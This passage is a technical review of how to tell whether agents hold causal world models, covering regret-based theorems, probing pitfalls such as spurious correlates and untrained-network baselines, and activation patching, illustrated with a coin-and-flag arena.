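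The result does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that observing even a perfect agent of this kind gives no bound on any transition probability. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. It would choose an action that works 60% of the time over one that works 50% of the time, and it would make the same choice if the first worked 99% of the time. The agent behind the screen also made a single decision, but its tester got finer information by mixing interventions to vary the odds.

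### Knowing the transitions but not the causes

A complete set of transition probabilities may not settle which features are causes and which are correlates. Suppose a longer version of the arena rearranges the coin and flag after every step. Both land on the left with probability 0.475, both land on the right with probability 0.475, and each of the two ways they can land apart has probability 0.025. An agent needs only these four numbers to plan perfectly for any goal. Whether the coin determines the flag or the flag determines the coin cannot be inferred from them, and it matters only when someone moves one of the two by hand.

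Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Success after someone has interfered with the arena is therefore stronger evidence than success at many new goals that an agent has separated the coin from the flag. The transition probabilities do contain some causal information, because they describe the effects of the agent's own actions.

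### Actions that affect the environment

Richens and Everitt excluded tasks in which the agent's action changes something that affects the reward, including most of what robots and game-playing agents do. They expected their result to extend to these tasks, and *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proved that it does.

An earlier workshop paper, Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, sets out the method in detail. One of its examples is a sprinkler controller that is rewarded for wet grass and penalized for using water. Turning on the sprinkler affects the reward directly, through the water penalty, and also through the environment, by wetting the grass.

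The workshop paper also includes a small example with an action and two variables, A and B, each of which is 0 or 1. The agent earns 1 if its action matches A. With B fixed at 0, its choice flips at 5/7, which gives a probability of 0.7 that A is 0. With B fixed at 1, the same method gives 0.1. The two probabilities differ, so B influences A.

To use the method, the tester must already know which variables the action directly affects and how. The agent must also be optimal, although Ceriscioli and Mohan say they are working on agents with some regret. The number of calculations grows exponentially with the number of variables. But the method works for tasks with several steps and for environments with several agents. In those environments, one robust agent can be enough to recover the whole causal model and calculate the best policies for the others.

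### The theorems of 2026

The 2025 theorem on goals assumed an agent that never randomises and observes the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both assumptions and shows that a world model can be recovered from less general agents. It also describes a case in which recovery is impossible. If every state looks the same to the agent, the best policy may not depend on the transition probabilities.

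The same paper observes that the goals in the 2025 proof require the agent only to judge which of two events is more likely if it moves at random, not to move around intelligently. This weakens the result somewhat, because being good at these goals is close to being good at forecasting. The premise is therefore nearer to the conclusion than the phrase "general agent" suggests, and an agent that is excellent at ordinary tasks could still be poor at these judgements.

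Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the requirement of low regret on every goal with low average regret, which is much easier to measure. The proofs turn predictions into bets on whether an event will happen. Regret is now the shortfall as a share of the best possible success rate. If the event's probability differs from one half by m, and the agent makes the worse bet with probability w, then

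regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

A regret of 0.03 allows the agent to bet wrongly only 4% of the time on an event with probability 0.8, but about 16% of the time on an event with probability 0.55. Near-even bets therefore reveal little about what the agent has learned.

Simple bets also cannot distinguish a probability of 0.6 from one of 0.9, because the best bet is the same for both. Nayebi solves this by offering the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Varying that chance shows where the agent's preference switches, which gives an estimate of the event's probability. With ten different lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the typical error in this estimate is at most about 0.15.

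This approach gives a result about memory. Suppose an agent sees the coin before a screen comes down, and the coin then stays on the same side with probability 0.8. The screen looks the same whether the coin started on the left or the right. If the agent's memory is also the same in both cases, its regret on bets about the coin's side averages at least 0.375, whatever it does. Average regret below 0.375 therefore proves that the agent's memory differs between the two cases.

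Nayebi also shows that even perfect behaviour reveals only the average effects of actions, and cannot in general settle counterfactual claims about a particular episode. For example, two buildings might each have two doors that open half the time. In the first building the doors always open or stay shut together, while in the second exactly one opens each time. An agent that tries one door per visit sees the same odds in both buildings. But when the door it tries opens, the other door would also have opened in the first building and would have stayed shut in the second.

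All these proofs also depend on which tasks the tester uses. An agent can achieve low regret without making distinctions that no task requires, so the tester must include tasks that require the distinctions being tested.

The earlier theorems show how to recover the model by comparing the agent's choices when it is given different goals or told about changes. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers an agent that isn't told its task or environment and sees only its own history. Anything it knows about either must be in its memory, so the paper examines what that memory has to contain. Most deployed agents are closer to this case, since they aren't told when their surroundings change.

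### Applying the theorems to a real agent

No tester can check the premise in full. A two-valued variable has four local interventions: leave it alone, swap its values, or fix it at either value. Ten such variables have 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million, not counting mixtures of interventions. The experiments with moved coins and swapped camera views each tried only a few changes. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer changes still implies some causal knowledge, but they do not prove how much.

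An agent that relies on a correlate does not meet the premise of low regret. Suppose the agent behind the screen treats the flag as a 95% reliable guide even when the tester has placed it by hand. With the switch down and the flag on the left, its choice flips at about 0.26 instead of 0.5. With the flag on the right, it never goes left, and its regret is 0.3 when the tester leaves the coin alone. A tester who wrongly assumed low regret would conclude that moving the flag affects the coin.

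A tester who built the arena and knows the true probabilities can tell from the same flip points that the agent acts as if the coin were on the left with probability 0.95, when the true probability is 0.5. Richens and colleagues note that their procedure can also be read as recovering the agent's own model of the world, whether or not that model is correct, as long as the agent's behaviour is consistent with it.

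High regret does not prove that an agent lacks a causal model. Richens and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned a good model but makes planning mistakes. Its choices may not reveal the model, although a probe of its activations might.

Low regret also doesn't show where the model is or whether the agent uses it. An agent could be just a table with an entry, "left" or "right", for each of 1,000 announced mixtures. With the switch up, the entries change from "right" to "left" a third of the way through, and a tester can calculate the probability of 0.75 from that. But 0.75 appears nowhere in the table, and the agent never computes it. Richens and colleagues accept this limit. Their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent plans with it.

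They see advantages in working from behaviour. The method needs no access to the network's weights, and it avoids the question of whether the model was in the agent or in the probe. They also argue that editing an agent's activations and looking for sensible changes in its behaviour risks circular reasoning, because assuming sensible behaviour under interventions nearly amounts to assuming a causal model. This objection is weaker when researchers measure the change in behaviour and could have found none.

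Richens and colleagues infer that the activations of a capable enough agent must also encode the world model, because a network's choices depend on its activations. This holds for the activations over all inputs taken together. But in a single run the network only has to make one choice, so the activations at any given site may contain just enough information for that choice and no probability that a probe could read.

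## Reading the cause from the activations with probes

A probe tests whether the activations at a site encode a feature such as the coin's side. In this section, "world model" means whatever inside the agent represents the present state. Researchers have used probes on networks that play Sokoban or Othello, on simulators of Atari games and on language-model agents.

### The procedure

1. Choose a site. The arena agent has only one hidden layer. In a larger network, testers usually try several layers and several moments in the episode.
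2. Run the agent through many scenes and record the activations at the site, along with the coin's true side.
3. Fit the probe. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "right" if the total is positive. Fitting adjusts only the probe's weights and leaves the agent's alone.
4. Test the probe on episodes that played no part in the fitting. It is safest to hold out whole episodes, because neighbouring frames of one episode are nearly identical and a probe can score well by recognising them.
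5. Repeat the process with three comparisons: the raw inputs in place of the activations, labels shuffled at random among the scenes, and an untrained network of the same design.

Comparing the probe's accuracy on activations with its accuracy on raw inputs shows whether the network has made the coin easier to read or has lost information about it. With shuffled labels, accuracy on new episodes should be no better than chance, and a higher score suggests information has leaked from the fitting data into the test. The untrained network shows how much a probe can read before the agent has learned anything.

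The usual score for a probe is accuracy when the feature has two values, and R² when it is a quantity such as distance. R² is the share of the variation that the probe accounts for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

### A coin probe that reads the flag

Suppose a tester trains a probe to predict the coin's side from an agent whose only activation is the flag's side, F. The best probe guesses that the coin is beside the flag, which is right in 95% of ordinary scenes. Testing on held-out episodes doesn't expose this reliance on the flag, because the flag predicts the coin equally well there. The probe's accuracy drops to 50% on balanced data, where the tester makes all four arrangements of coin and flag equally common.

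Balanced test data is not enough if the tester fitted the probe on ordinary scenes. Consider a network that encodes both objects but whose flag activation is five times as large, so that h₁ = C and h₂ = 5F. Most probes include a penalty on large weights to prevent overfitting. One common type minimises

average of (C − w₁h₁ − w₂h₂)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A small weight on h₂ has a large effect on the prediction, so the penalty favours the flag. With λ = 0.5 and ordinary scenes, the fitted probe computes about 0.29C + 0.63F, which means it follows the flag whenever the two disagree. The table gives the accuracy of this type of probe for four networks.

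| Activations | Fitted and tested on ordinary scenes | Fitted on ordinary, tested on balanced | Fitted and tested on balanced scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| C and 5F | 95% | 50% | 100% |
| C and F | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Untrained: 0.3C − 0.8F and 0.6C + 0.5F | 95% | 50% | 100% |

Only the first network doesn't encode the coin, but its results in the first two columns match those of two other networks. Fitting the probe on balanced scenes distinguishes it from those two. Fitting on balanced scenes and then testing on ordinary ones is also unsafe. In 100 balanced scenes, the coin and flag might happen to be together in 53. A probe of the flag-only network would learn this slight imbalance, predict the coin's side from the flag, and score 95% on ordinary scenes.

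A probe can use the flag even when doing so doesn't improve its accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved this for probes trained to find the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes. Logistic regression, the most common kind of linear probe, approaches this boundary if trained long enough on data that a linear rule can separate. Suppose the coin's own activations are enough for perfect accuracy. If the flag agrees with the coin in the scenes closest to the boundary, the probe with the widest gap will still put some weight on the flag.

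*Probing the Probes* (2025) compares ordinary linear probes for a concept with probes deliberately fitted to features that accompany the concept but are not necessary for it. The ordinary probes often had high accuracy while relying heavily on these features.

Someone working from robot recordings may be unable to rearrange the scene, but *whitening* can partly make up for this. It rescales and recombines the activations before the probe is fitted, so that they are uncorrelated and all vary by the same amount. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) tried it on simulated data much like the arena. The correlate matched the label 90% of the time in training and 50% of the time in the test, and its scale was five times that of the cause. The data also had many dimensions of pure noise. An ordinary probe classified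 most of the 1,000 training examples by the correlate and used the noise to memorise the exceptions. With whitening, test accuracy was nearly perfect when there were fewer noise dimensions than examples, and still well above the ordinary probe's when there were more.

In the arena network with activations C and 5F, whitening gives a probe that reads only the coin, even when the tester fits it on ordinary scenes. Whitening doesn't help with the flag-only network, because that network doesn't encode the coin. It also cannot help if the coin and flag were together in every recorded scene, because then no calculation on the recordings can distinguish them.

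### How much of the work the probe does

A linear probe can miss information that the activations encode nonlinearly. Suppose a network's two activations are F and the product C × F, which is +1 when the coin and flag are on the same side and −1 otherwise. On balanced data, no weighted sum of these predicts the coin better than chance. A nonlinear probe, which is a small neural network, can multiply the two activations and recover the coin every time. But the probe has then computed the coin's side itself, and the agent may not have done so.

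The problem gets worse as probes get more powerful. If the activations preserve everything in the input, a large enough probe with enough data can learn any feature that the input determines, whatever the network has learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring this with a second task that the probe can solve only by memorising. The main task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from a language network called ELMo. The *control task* gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

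| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units removed much of this memorising with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which switches off random units during fitting and was then the most popular way to limit a probe, did not reliably help. Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

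Selectivity has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that there is no good reason to penalise a probe for being able to memorise, and that simple probes are more likely to misjudge what a network has learned. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task's random labels dropped substantially when a random network replaced the trained one, so that accuracy must depend partly on the activations and not on the probe alone. A reasonable compromise is to report both a linear probe and a small nonlinear one, with control scores for each, without treating selectivity as a measure of the probe alone.

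A probe can also be highly selective while reading the flag instead of the coin. Suppose the tester creates a control task by randomly labeling each of the arena's background patterns "left" or "right". A linear probe of the flag-only network would score 95% on the coin in ordinary scenes and about 50% on the backgrounds, so its selectivity would be high.

### Changing the rules behind the labels

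Hewitt and Liang's random labels have no structure, so they are a poor comparison for a feature that follows from rules, such as a robot's position after a series of moves. A network might encode only the list of moves, and the probe might compute the position from it. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) separate the network's contribution from the probe's by writing down a causal model of how the data arose and then changing its rules.

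The researchers trained a language model with 350 million parameters on a million short programs for a robot on an 8 × 8 grid. Each example gave the grid before the program ran, the grid afterwards, and the program, which was six to ten actions long. The model never saw the grids in between. After training, 92.4% of the programs it wrote for new pairs of grids were correct. The researchers wanted to know whether its activations also encoded the intermediate states: the robot's position, the direction it faced, and whether there was a rock in front of it.

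Their method has four steps:

1. Run new, randomly generated programs through the trained model and record its activations. The input leaves out the real final grid, which would give away information about the rules.
2. Fit a probe to predict the true intermediate states and measure its accuracy.
3. Recalculate the intermediate states of the same programs under altered rules, in which "turn right" turns the robot left, "turn left" moves it forward, and "move" turns it right. Fit a new probe to predict these from the same activations.
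4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

If the activations held only the list of actions, the probe would have to compute the states itself under either set of rules, and the two accuracies should be about equal. Higher accuracy on the true states means the model's training made them easier to read than the altered ones.

The ideal experiment would instead retrain the language model on data from the altered world and see how much worse a probe for the true states became. This is expensive, so Jin and Rinard prove that their subtraction gives a safe underestimate under certain conditions. Write acc(X, Y) for the accuracy of a probe for the states of world Y on a model trained in world X, and call the true world M and the altered one M′. Retraining would measure acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M). If acc(M, M′) is at least as large as acc(M′, M), then

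acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′) ≤ acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M),

and the left-hand side requires only a second probe. Their full definition of a valid comparison adds that the altered world must be no harder to learn and probe than the true one. Permuting the three actions satisfies both conditions by symmetry, because the altered world is the same as the true one with the names of the actions exchanged.

The researchers also distinguished states that the training data determine from states that they do not. The model had seen the grid after six to ten actions, as the final grid of some program. It had never seen the grid after one to five actions or after more than ten, so other rules for those stages could have fitted its data equally well.

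| States | Probe | Raw accuracy | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 6–10 actions | One hidden layer | About 48% | About 12 points |
| After 6–10 actions | Two hidden layers | About 51% | About 15 points |
| After 1–5 or 11–15 actions | One hidden layer | About 52% | About 4 points |
| After 1–5 or 11–15 actions | Two hidden layers | About 58% | About 7 points |

Subtraction reverses the order of the raw accuracies, which alone would have suggested that the model encoded the unseen stages better. Linear probes scored lowest throughout, but their differences were also positive, as were the differences when the researchers fitted a probe on one group of states and tested it on the other. This is good evidence that the model had learned something about the intermediate states, although the probes would have reached most of their raw accuracy even if it had not.

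The result depends on the choice of altered rules. When Jin and Rinard only swapped "turn left" and "turn right", the difference was about zero. They explain that the robot's path is then usually a mirror image of the true one, so a probe can easily get the altered states from the true ones. A zero from one comparison is therefore not evidence against the encoding. They add that one positive result is enough to accept it, but a tester who tried many sets of rules before finding one that worked should correct for the number of attempts.

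Latent causal probing also needs a world whose rules the tester knows and can alter. Jin and Rinard point out that it may not work for a feature like part of speech, since it is unclear what English would look like if "dog" were an adverb. The method also doesn't remove the need for balanced data, because if a correlate varied with the robot's position under the true rules, both the language model and the probe could rely on that correlate.

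### Dead salmon and untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has similar problems. Its first example is BERT, a language network, with random weights. From the network's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple probe predicted whether each review was positive with better than chance accuracy. A search through the layers also found many activation patterns that correlated with the answer. Probing 100 sites at the usual 5% threshold should produce about five false positives, and standard corrections for multiple tests remove this second kind of error.

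Corrections do not remove the first kind, because a random network really does pass on information from its input. The paper's remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on B untrained networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of untrained networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1).

With 20 untrained networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a modest number is enough to pass the usual threshold. The paper applies the test to three published kinds of result, with B = 100:

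- Every layer of trained BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks.
- For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks.
- For the latitude and longitude of places, a probe of the small language model Pythia-160m had an R² of about 0.45 before the first layer had done anything, using only the numbers that stand for each word. After passing through layers with random weights, the R² was still about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better, and by the last ones the gap was far larger than the random variation.

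The third experiment randomised the layers but kept the trained word embeddings, so it measured the contribution of the trained layers. Randomising the embeddings too would have measured the contribution of all the training. Other comparisons use partly trained networks or rotate the activations at random. These comparisons measure different things, and according to the paper, researchers should report which one they chose.

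This test shows whether training made a feature easier to read, so an agent can fail it even when the feature is present and important. In the arena, the coin is plainly visible, and the untrained network in the earlier table mixes the coin and flag without losing either. A coin-follower and 100 such untrained networks would all score 100% on balanced data, giving p = 101/101 = 1, even though the coin controls everything the coin-follower does. The test is more useful when the agent has to infer the feature, as with the robot's intermediate states. A score well below the untrained networks' suggests that training has discarded the feature, as it has in the flag-only agent.

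### What a failed probe means

Something like this may have happened in CoinRun, where agents run to the end of the level and ignore the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained helper policies to decide, at each step, whether such an agent should act for itself or hand over to an expert. A helper that received the game's images called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Another, which received the activations of the agent's second-to-last layer, called the expert mostly near ledges, and less often with a coin present (6.1%) than without one (13.4%).

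The coin was in the images, so the researchers suggest that the agent's activations did not represent it. This evidence is indirect because the helpers learned from reward and were not trained to report the coin. Asking for help near ledges worked well, so the coin might have been readable from the layer but unnecessary for the helpers' strategy. A probe fitted on levels with randomly placed coins would be a more direct test.

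Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, gives a fuller account of why a feature may be missing. The networks in that paper learn to reproduce and predict observations, and the probes look at the state they build up while doing so. The three questions are:

- *Reachability*: does anything in the training signal contain enough information to identify the feature?
- *Admission*: can a probe recover the feature from the trained network's state, above a threshold set in advance?
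- *Assignment*: if the network could have obtained the feature in several ways, which one does it use?

The main experiment on admission used images that depended on four hidden quantities, with a large distraction on top. A linear probe of the images recovered all four with an R² of about 0.85, so the information was available. A probe of the network's state recovered them with an R² of only 0.10 when the network also had to predict a single reward-like number that combined the four, and 0.765 when it had to predict all four.

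Those two networks also differed in how they represented and predicted their targets, so Vakalis ran another comparison that varied only the number of independent targets, from one to four. Each network's state contained as many of the quantities as the network had targets. A quantity counted as present only if it was clearly more readable than in networks that learned from shuffled targets or only reproduced the images. Giving a single target more weight in training did not add a second quantity.

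An agent trained on one reward may therefore store only the combination of features that the reward depends on, so a probe for any single feature could fail. But this applied only to what the network had not already learned in other ways. In an environment where all four quantities were easy to see in every frame, the network stored them all by learning to reproduce the frames, and extra targets made no difference.

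A network can also fail to store information in its input. In another environment, one number governed how an observation changed over time, and no single frame revealed it. A simple calculation on successive frames recovered the number with an R² of 0.81, but probes found no trace of it in the network's state. Tracking it would have reduced the network's total training loss by only about 0.3%. When Vakalis trained the network to predict the number directly, a probe of the state recovered it with an R² of 0.78. That result comes from one training run, and a second run memorised its training episodes until Vakalis increased the weight on the new target tenfold.

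### Which route carried the information

Assignment is the closest of the three to the coin-and-flag problem, because an agent could learn the coin's side by looking at the coin or inferring it from the flag. In Vakalis's experiment, a network could learn a hidden property of a simulated system either from single frames or from how the system responded to actions over time. Vakalis predicted in advance that the network would rely on the source whose removal increased training loss more, and chose two settings in which the order of the losses was reversed.

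The prediction failed. The network relied on single frames in both settings, including the one where losing the information spread over time raised the training loss more. It could have used that information, since a network trained without the informative frames learned the property from it with an R² of 0.90. How much a feature reduces training loss therefore does not reliably predict whether the network relies on it. The experiment does not explain why the network relied on single frames.

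To find the source of a probe's reading, Vakalis replaced one stream of information with the same stream from another episode and checked whether the reading changed. The same test works in the arena when a probe reads the coin's side from an agent's activations. The tester can replace the flag with the one from another episode and leave the coin alone. If the reading changes with the flag, the probe was picking up the flag.

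The outcome can also vary between training runs that differ only by chance. In one setting where the information over time was barely learnable, 9 of 20 networks stored the property well enough to pass the threshold (95% interval: 23% to 68%). A probe result from one trained agent may therefore be weak evidence about other agents trained the same way.

The information may be present even when the probe falls below the threshold. In a related experiment, the probe could not recover a property from the information over time, but that information still slightly improved the network's predictions. A linear probe could also miss a nonlinear or widely spread encoding. All of these experiments used small networks in artificial environments, so the exact figures may not apply to large agents.

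### A readable feature may be unused

Even if a probe passes every check, the agent may not use the information the probe reads. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained a network to predict the next state of a swinging pendulum. A linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy from the activations with an R² of 1.00. The researchers then overwrote the energy reading with its value from a different state. The correlation between the change in energy and the change in the network's prediction was only −0.01. The network can calculate the next state from the pendulum's position and speed, without the energy.

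The energy reading could still be used for prediction. When the researchers trained a new output on the same activations to predict how far the pendulum would swing, overwriting the energy changed that output almost exactly as expected, with a correlation of 0.97. They caution that their method can underestimate how much a network uses the energy, because the network may hold other copies of it that the overwriting leaves intact.

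*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found a similar gap in language models trained on sequences of balanced brackets. Probes could read how deeply nested each bracket was, even in unfamiliar kinds of sequence, but deleting the part of the activations that the probes relied on had almost no effect on the models' behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites a parallel in human vision, where researchers can read an object's category from many brain areas, but only some of those areas predict how people categorise it.

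A probe's weights also do not show whether the network uses the direction they pick out. Joshi and colleagues note that many probes can be equally accurate while picking out different directions in the activations, and accuracy does not show which of them, if any, the network uses. If an agent held two copies of the coin's side and only one affected its action, a probe could read either copy with perfect accuracy.

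The arena agent that encodes both objects but walks to the flag has the same gap. A coin probe fitted and tested on balanced scenes scores 100%, and it does decode the coin. But the coin's activation has no effect on the action. To discover this from the agent's internals, the tester has to change that activation and see whether the agent walks the other way.

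## Using activation patching to see what the agent acts on

Here, "world model" again means whatever inside the agent represents the present state. Activation patching tests which parts of it control behaviour. If replacing the activations at a site with those from a different scene makes the agent walk the other way, that site affects the action.

### The procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the usual steps. In the arena they are:

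1. Choose a *base* scene and a *source* scene that differ in one feature. For example, the coin and flag are both on the left in the base, and only the coin is on the right in the source.
2. Run the agent on the source scene and record the activations at the site.
3. Run the agent on the base scene. When the computation reaches the site, overwrite its activations with the recorded ones and let the later layers compute as usual.
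4. Compare the action with the one the agent takes in the base scene without a patch.
5. Repeat with many pairs of scenes and with other sites.

One agent encodes both the coin and the flag but walks to the flag. Patching its coin activation from −1 to +1 doesn't change where it goes, while patching its flag activation makes it go to the right.

The difference between the two scenes determines what patching can reveal. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a language model completes "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the network that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that store the language.

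Source scenes from ordinary arena episodes would be a poor choice, because the coin and the flag are usually on the same side. If the tester patched the flag-follower's flag activation from such scenes, the agent would walk to the side of the source's coin 95% of the time, and the site would seem to encode the coin's position. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out that a patching score is an average over the tests the experimenter chose to run. A report of a patching score should therefore describe how the experimenter chose the scenes.

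### Measuring the effect

Most agents compute a score for each action and prefer the action with the highest score. Let the margin m be the score for "right" minus the score for "left". A common measure of a patch's effect is

effect = (m patched − m base) / (m source − m base),

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if the agent behaves as it would in the source scene.

Suppose an agent's margin is 3h₁ + h₂, where h₁ is the coin's side and h₂ is the flag's, with −1 for left and +1 for right. The margin is −4 when both objects are on the left and +4 when both are on the right. Patching h₁ from the second scene into the first gives a margin of +2, an effect of 0.75. Patching h₂ instead gives −2, an effect of 0.25. Only the first patch changes the action, so a tester who counted changed actions would conclude that the flag has no influence. But if fog cut the coin activation to a quarter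 of its normal size, the flag's side would determine the agent's action.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer a difference in scores for this reason. They warn that probabilities can mislead, because the same increase in a score may raise an action's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. A difference in scores can mislead too, because a patch that merely broke the computation could move the margin from −4 to 0, which counts as an effect of 0.5. Checking each action's score separately helps to expose this, as does adding a third exit.

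The formula also fails when the source and base scenes have the same margin, as they do for a coin-follower when only the flag moves. The raw change in the margin is a safer measure in that case. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that different measures, and different ways of altering the input, could lead to different conclusions about the same network.

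### Four sources for every base

The four versions of each scene, which separated coin-followers from flag-followers by their behaviour, can also serve as sources for patches. The base has both objects on the left. The "neither moved" source should be a different scene with the objects in the same places, perhaps with different lighting or a different background, because patching a scene into itself changes nothing and only checks the code.

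| What the site carries | Neither moved | Coin moved | Flag moved | Both moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin's side, and the agent uses it | Left | Right | Left | Right |
| The flag's side, and the agent uses it | Left | Left | Right | Right |
| The coin's side, but the agent does not use it | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| Whether coin and flag are together, and the agent uses it to correct the flag | Left | Right | Right | Left |

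The last row describes an agent that multiplies its activations F and C × F to recover the coin's side. Patching either activation alone gives a confusing result, so the tester has to patch both to see that the agent follows the coin.

The formula for the effect of moving the coin also works for patches. If moving the real coin has an effect of 0.85 and patching one site has an effect of 0.60, patching that site reproduces about 70% of the coin's effect. The percentages for different sites need not add up to 100%, because two sites may carry the same information.

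Patching a site near the output can also produce the result in the first row, even if that site encodes the agent's decision to go left or right and not the coin's side. In an agent that follows the coin, the decision always matches the coin's side, so the test can't distinguish them. To separate them, the tester needs a scene where the path to a coin on the right begins with a step to the left.

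### Erasing, adding and editing by hand

Testers can also erase a feature by setting its activations to zero or to their average. They can add a direction, usually the average difference between activations in two groups of scenes. Or they can set an activation to a value based on a guess about what it means. The table shows how these edits would affect a coin-follower and a flag-follower that each encode both objects, in a scene where both objects are on the left.

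| Edit | New coin and flag activations | Coin-follower | Flag-follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the coin activation from a scene where only the coin moved | 1 and −1 | Right | Left |
| Set the coin activation to zero | 0 and −1 | No preference | Left |
| Add "coin right minus coin left", averaged over ordinary scenes | 1 and 0.8 | Right | Right |
| Add the same difference, averaged over balanced scenes | 1 and −1 | Right | Left |
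| Set the coin activation to 5 by hand | 5 and −1 | Right | Left |

The third row is easy to misread. In ordinary scenes the flag is usually beside the coin, so adding the "coin direction" changes the flag activation by 1.8 as well as the coin activation by 2. This turns the flag-follower around, and a tester might wrongly conclude that this agent acts on the coin.

Erasing a site's activations shows that the site matters but reveals less about what information it carries, since the network may use the same activations for something else. Erasing also sets activations to zero, an arbitrary value that many of them are never near. Editing activations by hand tests the tester's interpretation most directly but may introduce values the network would never produce. Patching uses values the network did produce, although they can still form an unnatural combination with the rest of the base run.

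### Did the edit change the right thing?

Any of these edits may fail to change the intended feature fully, or may change others along with it. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure both problems in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* They tested edits on the language network BERT as it chose between verb forms in sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door". The verb has to agree with "boy", so the subject's number (singular or plural) is the cause of the correct verb form. The number of "keys" is only a correlate, because nearby nouns often match the subject in real text but don't affect the verb.

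*Completeness* is how fully the edit changes the target feature, and *selectivity* is how well it leaves other features alone. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is a different quantity.) Both scores come from separate probes, which the researchers trained on data where the two numbers were independent. For an edit that switches a feature to a new value,

completeness = 1 − d(probe's reading after the edit, certainty in the new value),

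selectivity = 1 − d(reading of the other feature before, reading after) / (largest possible d),

where d is the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Suppose a tester tries to switch the coin from left to right. Afterwards, the coin probe gives "right" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. The flag probe's probability for "left" drops from 0.95 to 0.57, a distance of 0.38 out of a possible 0.95, so selectivity is 0.6. The harmonic mean of the two, which Canby and colleagues call *reliability*, is 0.72.

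They compared six methods at BERT's last layer, each at its most reliable setting. Four of them are:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Switches the feature, using linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches the feature, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Erases the feature, using linear probes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
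| RLACE | Erases the feature, using a linear method | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP used the same probes, so the difference between them comes from switching a feature instead of erasing it. Canby and colleagues suggest that erasing has no natural target, because "boy" can be replaced with "boys" but no English noun lacks grammatical number. The nonlinear switching methods were the most reliable in the first nine of BERT's twelve layers, so the best method at one layer may not be the best at another.

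Under most settings, AlterRep also reduced how often BERT chose the correct verb form from 98.6% of the time to almost never. This suggests that BERT acts on the subject's number, but a selectivity of 0.72 means the edits also disturbed the reading of the nearby noun, and Canby and colleagues do not claim to have settled the question.

A later method, HDMI, edits activations without using a probe. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, adjust the activations in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the target word's score minus the original word's score. They use probes only to grade the result. On the same kind of agreement sentences, HDMI had a reliability of 0.87 on the language model Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.77 for AlterRep. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, the figures were 0.89 and 0.49. However, on one set of sentences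 for Llama-3-8B, HDMI scored 0.63 and FGSM scored 0.96.

HDMI selects edits for their effect on the output, so the changed output is not evidence that the network was using the subject's number. The probe readings are more informative. If a tester used HDMI to push a flag-follower's activations towards "go right", the flag reading would change but the coin reading would not. The low completeness for the coin would suggest that the agent was following something else.

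Patching a whole site is complete at that site, because everything there comes from the source run. It is selective only to the extent that the source scene matches the base scene apart from the property being tested.

### The agent that wanted the cheese and the corner

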